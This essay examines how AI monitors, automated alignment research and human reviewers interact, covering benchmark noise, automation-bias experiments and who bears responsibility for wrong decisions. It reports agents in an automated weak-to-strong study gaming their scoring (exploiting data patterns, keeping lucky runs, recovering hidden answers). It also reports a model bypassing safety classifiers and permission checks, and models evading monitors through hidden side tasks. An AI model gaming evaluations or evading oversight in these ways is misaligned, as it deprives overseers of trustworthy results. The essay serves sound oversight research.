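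In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. Training on the best set, which had around 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap between the checkpoint and a perfect safety score. The released version of Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

This is an impressive result for so little data, but the two percentages come from an audit of only ten failures, and Anthropic's full training also has to address many other things that the audit doesn't measure. The search and the final score both used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model tests another in simulated conversations and an AI judge scores the behaviour. In the main study, the agents never optimised for Petri, so it was a separate test of methods they had developed on other benchmarks. Here Sonnet 5 had more than 50 attempts to raise its Petri score, and the best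 of that many noisy scores usually overstates real performance a little, even without cheating.

Suppose 50 methods are equally good and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the highest score will be about 7 points above the true value. The real noise could be much smaller, and some methods were surely better than others, but a new audit with different scenarios would show how much of the 65% was luck. It would also give a person better evidence than the top leaderboard score.

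### A score of 0.97 that did not carry over

An earlier Anthropic study had already shown how far a leaderboard can mislead. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, describes nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. They worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. Researchers study it as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered:

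gap recovered = (strong model's score with weak labels − weak model's score) ÷ (strong model's score with correct labels − weak model's score)

Two researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap between the weak model's score and the score the strong model could reach with correct labels. The agents recovered 0.97 of the gap in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. If the weak model scores 60% and the strong one could reach 80%, the researchers' result would mean a score of 64.6% and the agents' result a score of 79.4%.

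The winning method also worked fairly well on new kinds of task, recovering 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding results worse. When Anthropic tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the improvement was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from noise.

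Anthropic's summary calls the method tested in production the agents' most effective. The full report, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives its earlier score as 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may not have been tested in production. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to get a strong enough signal out of Sonnet 4, and they tested only one idea. Still, they found that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents used to develop them. A decision-maker who saw only the 0.97 score would have had no reason to expect that dependence.

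The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. They exploited accidental patterns in the data, kept the luckiest runs and recovered some hidden answers from the scoring system. The researchers patched the test environment, and the agents found new shortcuts. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, though neither account gives their number. Some shortcuts had passed a test on unfamiliar questions because the same accidental patterns appeared there.

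The disqualifications are evidence that people overruled a score when they had reason to think it was wrong. Anthropic concluded that automated research would need tamper-proof evaluations and human inspection of both results and methods. The August study made progress on tamper-proofing by keeping test examples away from the agents and hiding one benchmark from them entirely. It relied mainly on AI monitors to inspect the methods.

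### Errors that reviewers miss

Even if better monitors caught every agent that cheats, the research could still contain mistakes. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, 2026) argues that even without deliberate sabotage, automated research could produce a convincing but badly wrong case for releasing a dangerous model. The paper focuses on the "overall safety assessment", which estimates the probability that the next model isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal).

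Such an assessment depends on tasks where success has no clear definition and human judgement is systematically flawed. For example, someone has to judge whether a model's honesty in a test is good evidence of how it will behave after release. Developers can't release a powerful model in a dangerous setting just to find out. Scientists in other fields also make bad judgements, such as the long-held belief that light travels through a substance called the aether, but later experiments tend to correct them. In alignment research, the correction might come only after a misaligned model has caused a catastrophe.

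Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research has errors too, but they expect errors in research done by AI to be harder to spot, partly because training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice. The research can improve while reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors that remain, as can happen with a monitor trained on reviewed flags.

AI systems may also make mistakes that a human researcher wouldn't. In one example, an agent gives a file a name that reveals to the model under test that it is in a scheming evaluation. The large volume of research also leaves less time to check each piece, and some arguments may eventually be too hard for people to follow.

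Correlated evidence can mislead even if no individual result is wrong. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest the next model isn't scheming. Suppose that the estimated chance of scheming was 20% beforehand, that a scheming model would pass each paper's test half the time, and that a non-scheming model would always pass.

| | Ten independent tests | Tests with a 10% chance of sharing a fatal flaw |
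|---|---|---|
| Chance that a scheming model passes all ten | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| Chance of scheming after ten passes | 0.02% | 2.5% |

In the right-hand column, there is a 10% chance that all ten tests rest on the same false assumption and that any model would pass them. The final risk is then about 100 times higher than a reader would estimate by treating the tests as independent. Ten more papers with the same assumption would barely reduce that risk. A reviewer could read every paper carefully, find no mistakes, and still approve a model on evidence little stronger than one good test.

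The argument doesn't establish how common such errors are. Bowkis and colleagues cite existing models that attempt to cheat on impossible coding tasks or falsely report success, but note that many of these failures are easy to catch. They don't compare the number of hidden errors in AI research with the number in human research. The concern about correlation seems harder to dismiss, because companies already use copies of the same few models to do research and check it.

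### Who checks the benchmark?

Chen and colleagues reply directly to the worry about flawed reviewers. In their study, they write, "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works." An agent can't change its score on a benchmark with a clever argument, and the benchmark scores the hundredth method the same way as the first. The best evidence for this reply is that the top method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a benchmark hidden from the agents. The methods the researchers selected for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger.

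But people chose and validated the benchmarks. They inspected roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark, and accepted it only if the answers marked as correct in those examples were accurate and the benchmark tested the intended behaviour. This is a sensible check for obvious problems, but if 11% of a benchmark's answers were wrong, a random sample of 25 would still contain no errors about one time in 20. A flawed benchmark can do more damage than a reviewer's misjudgment of one method, because it can distort the ranking of every method the agents try.

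Many of the benchmarks score answers by a fixed rule, but some use a language model to grade them. In the main study's Petri audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both questioned the model and judged its answers. When a language model does the grading, the "objective benchmark" is another AI monitor, and somebody has to check its verdicts against an independent standard.

The tests of general ability were objective but not very sensitive. A method failed only if its model's 95% interval lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 questions and accuracy of around 70%, each interval extends more than 6 points either way, so a model could lose about 12 points and still pass. Accuracy at following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the tests rule out a collapse but don't show that ability is unchanged. Someone who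 saw only "passed" could easily conclude that the model had lost no ability.

A higher benchmark score didn't always mean a safer model. The researchers used Petri to audit four methods for deception, ranked from near the bottom to the top. The untrained model scored 7.5 on a scale where lower is safer.

| Position in the deception ranking | Petri score |
|---|---|
| Near the bottom | 8.1 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 |
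| Around the middle | 5.4 |
| Winner | 5.7 |

The top-ranked method was no better than the middle-ranked one, and the one near the bottom was worse than no training, although its benchmark score had improved slightly. A similar test on prompt injection, where a model follows instructions hidden in material it is processing, showed only a small gain above the middle of the ranking. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to settle the question, which Chen and colleagues treat as open. In these tests, the benchmarks separated bad methods from decent ones well but were much less useful for choosing the best.

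The reply therefore works best for narrow claims, such as that a certain kind of training reduces deception on certain tests. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned about judgements such as whether those tests predict behaviour in the real world. Chen and colleagues agree that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and that some failures are too new or rare to have a benchmark. People currently choose what to measure. If agents also start designing the benchmarks, a mistake in one could affect all the research that relies on it.

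### How AI-read transcripts enter a release decision

Companies already use transcripts read by AI to help decide whether to release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026), two versions of the same model, reports the company's pre-release tests. Much of the evidence on alignment comes from an automated behavioural audit and from monitoring the model's use inside the company.

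*Automated Behavioral Audit* describes an earlier version, used in April for Claude Mythos Preview. According to this unofficial summary, an AI investigator used about 1,150 handwritten scenarios to run 2,300 sessions with the model, and an AI judge scored the model's behaviour on roughly 30 measures. People decided which situations to test, but an AI made the initial judgement of what happened in each.

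*Section 4b*, from the same unofficial summary, reports that Anthropic tested whether Claude models acting as judges rated transcripts higher when told that Claude had written them. For Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale, though some other Claude models showed a clearer bias. This is reassuring about favouritism, but a judge that doesn't favour Claude can still have the same blind spots as the model it is judging.

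Monitoring of internal use found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. It found no overtly malicious actions and no sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). In August, people at Anthropic were reading only about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts. If they read a similarly small share of Mythos 5.1's transcripts, the conclusion that nothing worse happened rests mostly on an AI's judgment.

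People still make the formal decision. According to the commentator thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, one Anthropic team evaluated that model's capabilities, another criticised the evaluation, the results went to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, and the chief executive had the final say. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also used advice from outside testers in its risk assessment and launch decision. Outside testers can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the company's own monitors, at least when they use their own tests and read the transcripts themselves.

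Some evidence suggests that the audit score alone didn't settle Anthropic's view of the risk. Mythos 5.1 did better on the audit than Mythos 5, but the company now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. It attributes the change to uncertainty after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic still released the model, so this case doesn't show what it would have done if the audit had missed a serious problem.

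An auditor can plant errors in ordinary flags to measure how often reviewers catch them, but that rate would be very hard to measure this way for release decisions, because companies release so few models. Suppose a company made 12 release decisions in a year, planted a serious error in the evidence for each one, and corrected it before anything went out. If the decision-makers missed all 12 errors, their true rate of catching them could still be as high as 22%. An auditor would learn more by testing the people who prepare the evidence, since they handle thousands of transcripts for every decision that reaches the chief executive.

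The system card includes a section titled "Claude's review of this assessment", so an AI also comments on the case for releasing the model. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. The company treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If it is, a clean monitoring report on Mythos 5.1 should count for less than an equally clean report on an earlier model.

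## Changes that return the decision to the reviewer

If an audit shows that reviewers are ratifying the monitor's flags, the operator can often fix the review process without replacing the reviewers. Each of the six changes below addresses one of the causes described earlier.

| Change | Cause it acts on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers record a judgement before they see the flag | Framing | A full reading of every case |
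| The file contains raw evidence and no verdict | Framing | More reading per case |
| Reviewers give reasons for upholding flags as well as for dismissing them | Incentives | Writing time |
| Managers fit the queue to the reviewers' hours | Workload | More staff or fewer flags |
| The queue includes random unflagged cases | Selection | Hours spent on mostly harmless cases |
| Reviewers can overturn a flag alone and without penalty | Incentives | Some wrong overrides |

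### A judgement before the flag

A cognitive forcing function is a device that makes people stop and think before they decide. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, people either answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it.

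| Choice of ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong suggestions. It didn't raise overall accuracy, apparently because people also rejected more of the right suggestions. Error sensitivity, roughly calculated from these averages, was about 0.08 when the suggestion appeared immediately and 0.19 with forcing. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a short wait. Participants found the forcing designs more complex to use.

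Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. That task is much closer to incident triage than one involving a photograph of a meal. *Who Does What?*, a review of how people use language models in decisions, notes that forcing has sometimes made automation bias worse.

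Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested whether doctors do better seeing the AI's opinion before or after giving their own, in a randomised trial with 70 US doctors. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on written diagnostic cases. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after consulting the AI. The difference between 85% and 82% could easily be chance, but on final diagnoses and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI first did about 9 points better. The AI alone scored 87%, and the researchers planted no errors in its advice, so the trial rewarded agreement. It can't show which order protects people better when the AI is wrong.

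In the trial, doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The AI was instructed to analyse the case first, but its supposedly independent analysis still seemed to drift toward what the doctors had written. An operator who wants two separate opinions therefore has to hide the reviewer's notes from the monitor as well as the flag from the reviewer.

People who commit to an answer first can also become attached to it. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted an AI's triage recommendation more, and accepted it more readily, when it matched their own judgement. If the reviewer and the monitor make the same mistake, judging first may only make the reviewer more confident in it.

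*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI tool that checks their notes at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. The tool runs when a clinician finishes a field, such as the diagnosis, and moves on, so its advice arrives after the clinician's own entry. Independent physicians who rated the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients' own reports of their recovery did not differ significantly. Several of the researchers work for Penda or for OpenAI, whose model the tool uses.

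Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. This suggests that reviewers should record their first judgement privately, so they can change it without awkwardness.

The Kenyan study compares help with no help, so it doesn't isolate the effect of judging first. Together, these results suggest that judging first gives some protection against wrong flags but doesn't reliably improve accuracy overall. It added about a minute per case for the doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial. It would add much more for someone reviewing an AI monitor's flags, because finding one suspicious passage in a long session takes far longer than checking a passage the monitor has marked.

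### Evidence without a verdict, and reasons for both answers

An option that needs fewer resources is to show the reviewer where to look without suggesting a conclusion, for example by quoting evidence. Quoted evidence helped in the fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, though not with more practised raters. Showing two opposing arguments had no measurable effect.

Whether extra material helps seems to depend on how easy it is to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* fits this pattern. Its participants looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar, using a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations, meant to make people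 think for themselves, reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but full explanations, which people can check quickly in such tasks, reduced it more. A monitor's paragraph about a user's probable intentions is much harder to check than a quoted message with the 20 messages around it.

Some reviewers will gain more than others. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites earlier work in which people who enjoy mental effort, described as having a high need for cognition, benefited more from explanations that came without a recommendation.

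If only a dismissal needs a written reason, a tired reviewer can save time by agreeing with the monitor. Requiring a reason for both answers removes that incentive. Writing for half a minute on each of the 1,080 flags in the running example would take nine of the 60 hours that two reviewers have for reading. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists a demand for reasons as a known forcing function, but there is little evidence that this change works on its own. Reviewers can also learn to paste the same sentence into every file.

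Many people dislike all of these measures. One commentator in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* (Communications of the ACM) expects professionals in medicine and law to tolerate the extra effort better than consumers, who usually abandon tools that demand it. Reviewers can't abandon the tool, but they may look for ways around it.

### A queue that people can read

Two reviewers with 60 hours a week between them can read 360 cases carefully at ten minutes each. The queue of 1,080 flags contains 80 harmful sessions, but only about 24 of those get a careful reading if the reviewers choose cases without knowing which matter. At the stricter threshold described earlier, the monitor flags about 150 sessions, 50 of them harmful, and the reviewers can read them all carefully. The monitor catches fewer harmful sessions at this threshold, but the reviewers read about twice as many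 of them carefully.

The comparison depends on what reviewers do with the flags they only glance at. If they uphold all of them, the looser threshold stops 56 more harmful sessions but also leads to action against about 700 harmless ones. An operator might accept that if the action is a warning message, but probably not if it is a ban.

Penda's experience supports fitting alerts to people's attention, though nobody has measured this effect separately. Clinicians had to request advice from the first version of the tool, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The new version checks every visit but interrupts only for serious problems, with milder advice behind an icon that clinicians can ignore. In testing, it raised too many serious alerts about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed that threshold. During the study, the share of visits that initially triggered a serious alert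 fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, apparently because they learned to avoid the problems it catches.

The stricter threshold uses only 25 of the 60 hours. Reviewers could spend the other 35 on a random sample of 210 unflagged sessions. On average, those 210 would contain 0.004 harmful sessions, so reviewers would almost never find one. But mixing them into the queue would keep reviewers from inferring that the monitor flagged a case just because it is there. This works only if the file hides the flag and the unflagged sessions look enough like flagged ones that reviewers can't tell them apart. Drawing most of them from just below the threshold would make them harder to pick out and more likely to include harm the monitor missed.

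### Authority to overturn

Faas and colleagues draw on a theory that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge, control over their own actions and the intention to do the job properly. Better files and shorter queues mostly supply the knowledge. They achieve little if a supervisor must approve every dismissal but no one has to approve an upheld flag. Equal treatment could mean that neither verdict needs approval, or that a senior colleague checks a random sample of both.

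Hospital records show how professionals use such authority over several years. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some still rejected half, while others accepted nearly all.

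The fall could mean that radiologists learned to trust a good system or that they stopped checking. We could tell which only by knowing what share of the positives they accepted were wrong. Some evidence suggests that overrides in the other direction, where radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found, were often mistaken. When these patients had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot on 54% of the scans. Treatment may have dissolved some clots in the meantime, so the share of wrong overrides was probably lower.

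Judges who use risk scores also vary in performance. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of algorithms in courts, reports that judges often override the algorithms but describes one study in which only some judges outperformed the algorithm.

### When the monitor is the better judge

None of the six changes removes a reviewer's good reason to defer to a more accurate monitor. A reviewer who feels free to disagree with such a monitor may make more mistakes.

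The best-known evidence for this objection is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of people or AI was better alone, by 0.23. Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference to this. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as in human-reviewed monitoring.

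The average hides a large split. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations over the people. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same interface for three tasks, including these two:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
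| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

An October 2026 update found the same pattern with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report that people working with AI showed a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 results measure the loss, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the studies, screened them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. The findings agree with the earlier analysis, which people carried out on almost entirely different studies, so the pattern is probably real.

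The objection is therefore sound for a reviewer who is weaker than the monitor and sees the same information. But it doesn't follow that people should stop disagreeing with monitors, because an operator can choose what to do with the disagreement. In the earlier example, a reviewer with 70% accuracy disagreed with 340 of 1,000 flags, of which 270 were right. Suppose the operator sends those 340 to a second reviewer who doesn't know the first verdict. If s is the second reviewer's accuracy on the disputed cases, then:

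mistakes = 30 + 340 × (1 − s)

Upholding every flag leaves 100 mistakes, so the second review helps if the second reviewer is right more than about 79% of the time. A specialist who is right 90% of the time would leave 64 mistakes, while a reviewer who is right 70% of the time would leave 132. The specialist reads only a third of the queue. But the first reviewer has to judge independently, because one who copies the monitor sends no cases to the specialist. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) similarly finds that combining independent human and AI judgements is more accurate than showing people the AI's advice.

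Having people and AI handle different parts of a task may work better than having them share it. Combinations that divided the work this way did better in the 2026 update, although that result is exploratory. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) used chest X-ray readings by 159 radiologists to test a rule that assigns each case to the AI, the radiologist or a radiologist with AI help. When the radiologist's time was assumed to cost nothing, the rule did slightly better than always using the same option. As the assumed cost rose, the rule assigned more cases to the AI, and eventually all of them.

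People also have more to add when they have information the algorithm lacks. In the Colorado child protection trial, Grimon and Mills could not test decisions by the algorithm alone for legal and practical reasons, so they estimated how it would have done. Social workers who saw the score probably did better than the score alone would have, and better than they would have under a rule requiring them to investigate every high-scoring child. The workers had read the new allegation, which the score did not reflect. They may also have considered whether an investigation would help the child, whereas the score only predicted risk.

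### Should a person decide every case?

One position is that a person should actually decide each case, and that the review should change in whatever ways this requires. The strongest support for it comes from cases like Colorado, where the reviewer knows something outside the file and the right outcome depends on the individual's circumstances. A person can also respond to a kind of case that no one expected when the monitor was designed and approved.

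Green argues that this position expects too much of the reviewer. Organisations usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. People also want consistency from algorithms and flexibility from reviewers, and these aims conflict. Green's example is a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges use risk scores only if the scores did not change their decisions, which leaves no reason to use the scores. Even perfect review would not fix a system that nobody should be using, such as one that violates basic rights.

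Green therefore wants institutions to justify using the system at all. An agency would first show in writing that no basic right rules out the algorithm, that the algorithm is accurate and open to inspection, and that the decision is suited to an algorithm. If the agency plans human review, it would also have to test that review, first with members of the public and then with practitioners in a laboratory, and keep monitoring it in use. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments may not use until the council approves a public report on it.

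How much a decision depends on judgement and how far the algorithm deserves trust determine the roles that Green recommends:

| | Little individual judgement needed | Much individual judgement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People alone |
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mainly the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

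Green accepts human review where tests show that it works and opposes simply removing it, so the two positions differ mainly on who carries the burden of proof. Green seems right that an operator should have to show that its own reviewers can catch errors, since reviewers in experiments often fail to.

Green wrote the proposal for governments, and an AI company has no city council to approve its monitors, so an outside evaluator or regulator would have to take that role. Companies change monitors often, and each change could make the old tests out of date. The approving body could also end up deferring to the agency's report, much as a reviewer defers to a flag.

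### Declaring the step automated

An operator can also announce that the monitor decides, remove the reviewer's name from each case, and use the saved hours for audits and appeals. In the running example, 50 of the 60 weekly hours would allow a careful reading of 300 random flags, enough to estimate the monitor's precision to within about 3 percentage points. The other 10 hours would cover 60 appeals.

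The audit would quickly show that this monitor is unfit to decide alone, because at a precision of about 7%, most of the sessions it acted against would be harmless. Openly declared automation suits monitors that are precise enough for the action they trigger. It also makes imprecision harder to ignore, because there is no signature to suggest that somebody checked each case.

An AI's accuracy elsewhere isn't enough to justify letting it replace the reviewer. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, estimates that the average AI has about a 0.89 chance of scoring a random exam with cancer above a random healthy one. In a new screening programme, that figure could plausibly range from 0.73 to 0.96. The review supports AI as a second reader but not yet as a replacement for the radiologist, even though Eisemann and colleagues found good results when they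 modelled closing exams the AI had tagged as normal.

Appeals can't reveal missed cases, so an operator that automates the decision still has to check random unflagged ones.

These considerations suggest different arrangements for the decisions that AI monitors now influence.

| Decision | Suitable arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing an AI agent | Declared automation, with staff deciding whether to restart | Delay can do harm, and staff can usually undo a wrong pause |
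| Disqualifying one of many research results | Declared automation, with people checking a random sample | A single mistake costs little |
| Reporting a user to the police | A person decides each case, and reads the conversation before the score | The decision depends on context and is hard to undo |
| Releasing a model | Named people decide, and first justify relying on evidence that an AI has read | The decision involves values, and there are too few releases for a statistical audit |
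| Acting on a monitor that nobody has tested | No action until the operator has justified its use | Reviewers can't be expected to make up for unknown faults |

Account bans are harder to assign to either human review or automation. They can seriously harm a user, but spending ten minutes reviewing each of the 11.4 million accounts Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026 would have taken about 1,800 full-time reviewers. A company could automate bans for violations it can verify mechanically, such as an account sharing its payment details with a known fraud ring. Reviewers would then have time to decide cases that depend on what a user meant, such as whether a violent scene is fiction.

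## Where responsibility lands

If a company wrongly bans a novelist because its AI monitor mistook a violent scene for a threat, at least five parties could be responsible: the reviewer who signed the ban, the person who set the monitor's threshold, the team that built the monitor, the managers who set staffing and targets, and the company itself. How much responsibility each bears depends partly on whether they could have changed the outcome, knew enough to see that something was wrong, and had the authority to act.

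Suppose this ban came from the queue of 1,080 flags that two reviewers have 60 hours to clear. One of them spent half a minute reading the monitor's summary and upheld the flag. The full conversation would have made it obvious that the scene was fiction.

| Candidate | Could they have changed the outcome? | Did they know enough? | Did they have the authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Yes, by opening the conversation, but not for every flag | Not from the summary | Over this account |
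| Person who set the threshold | Perhaps, if a stricter setting would have left this account unflagged | They could know how many false alarms to expect, but not which ones | Over the threshold |
| Team that built the monitor | Yes, by training it to recognise fiction | Only if they tested it on fiction | Over the monitor, but usually not over what the company does with a flag |
| Managers | Yes, by hiring reviewers or shortening the queue | They knew the queue and the hours | Over staffing and targets |
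| Company | Yes, in any of these ways | Its staff did between them | Over everything |

The managers come closest to a clear yes on all three questions. Reading every flag carefully would take 180 hours and they paid for 60, so they could easily work out that most flags would not get a careful reading. They knew nothing about this novelist, but they could predict that the process would produce bans like this one.

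Authority is different from ability. An engineer with database access may be able to restore an account without being allowed to, and a reviewer who is allowed to overturn a flag may not know how. Not knowing is a weaker excuse for someone who could have found out, so the builders can't defend themselves by saying they never tested the monitor on fiction.

The company shares responsibility because knowledge is often divided among its staff. The builders may know that the monitor confuses fiction with threats, and the managers may know that nobody has time to check. If the two groups never talk, no one person knows both facts, but the company could have put them together. Unlike the reviewer, it can also restore the account and pay compensation.

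### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

The first two questions come from a common view of responsibility. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, holds that people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among suitable alternatives. This condition is easy to apply to ordinary machines. The manufacturer specifies how the machine will behave, and whoever operates it within the specification accepts responsibility for what happens. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible.

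Matthias argues that learning machines break this arrangement, because neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what the machine will do. One example is a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images. Its programmers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms, much as an operator might set a low threshold for a monitor. A false diagnosis harms a healthy patient, but the programmers did the best they could and the program's limits were known. Matthias concludes that nobody can justly take the blame in such cases, and calls this the responsibility gap.

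In a footnote, Matthias rejects the idea of closing the responsibility gap by having an expert check each output and take responsibility for it. Matthias argues that the program exists for places that have no expert, and that if every machine could have an expert to check it, nobody would need the machine. This is too strong as a general claim, because a monitor can usefully pick out 1,080 sessions from a million for people to check. But it applies well to a company whose monitors flag far more transcripts than its staff can read.

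The gap is also narrower for monitors than Matthias's argument suggests. An operator can measure how many harmless sessions a monitor flags, even though nobody can predict which ones. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they can't rule out a particular error. But someone who knowingly chooses the looser threshold in the million-session example accepts about 900 extra false alarms to catch 30 more harmful sessions. It is fair to ask them to defend that choice, even though they could not have foreseen who would be affected.

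Matthias worries that nobody can fairly take the blame, while Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries that the wrong person will take it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator. The operators had to infer it from another tank, and they were misled because that tank stayed full. Plant managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident, but chose to keep the reactor running. The operators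 were in much the same position as a reviewer who can overturn a flag but sees only the monitor's summary.

In another case, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The local police chief soon said Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver could face charges. Federal investigators later reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in emergency braking was switched off while Uber's software was driving.

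The people in these cases did make mistakes. The operators shut off the pumps, and video showed the safety driver looking down before the crash. Elish argues that focusing on the operator can hide the role of other people who had as much control or more. The operator isn't always the focus. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, press reports and lawsuits focused on the machine and its manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and that the accidents became public only after months of investigation. A reviewer whose name is on a ban is much more exposed to blame, especially if the ban makes the news before anyone has investigated.

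### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, treat responsibility as a design problem. They start from the debate about autonomous weapons but intend their account to apply more widely. They agree that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, since that person might only press a button by reflex when a light comes on.

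They set two conditions for meaningful human control. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the tracing condition, an outcome must always be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation.

Tracking is a property of the whole pipeline. If the company wants to ban people who make threats but not novelists, the outcome should change when the violent passage turns out to be fiction. Error sensitivity measures how much the reviewer contributes to tracking. A reviewer who approves every flag contributes nothing, but the pipeline could still meet much of the tracking condition if the monitor reliably recognises fiction.

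When a reviewer merely ratifies a monitor's flag, the greatest harm is that responsibility for a bad outcome becomes harder to trace. If a company openly automates a decision, an investigator can trace a bad outcome to whoever approved the automation. In de facto delegation, nobody approved it, and the log leads to the reviewer, who may have had very little influence on the result. Recording a reviewer's name on every case can therefore make a pipeline look traceable when it isn't.

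### What the reviewer's signature means

There is still a good case for holding the reviewer responsible. The reviewer accepted the job and had the power to overturn the flag. Other people relied on the signature, including managers who thought someone had checked the case. A reviewer who signs without reading also knows that no check took place, and may be the only person who does. A former Cigna doctor who submitted 50 denials in 10 seconds could hardly claim not to know this.

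A clear rule also has practical advantages. US aviation regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over it. Everyone knows before takeoff who will answer for the flight, and the pilot has a strong reason to be careful. Without such a rule, each of the five candidates could blame the other four.

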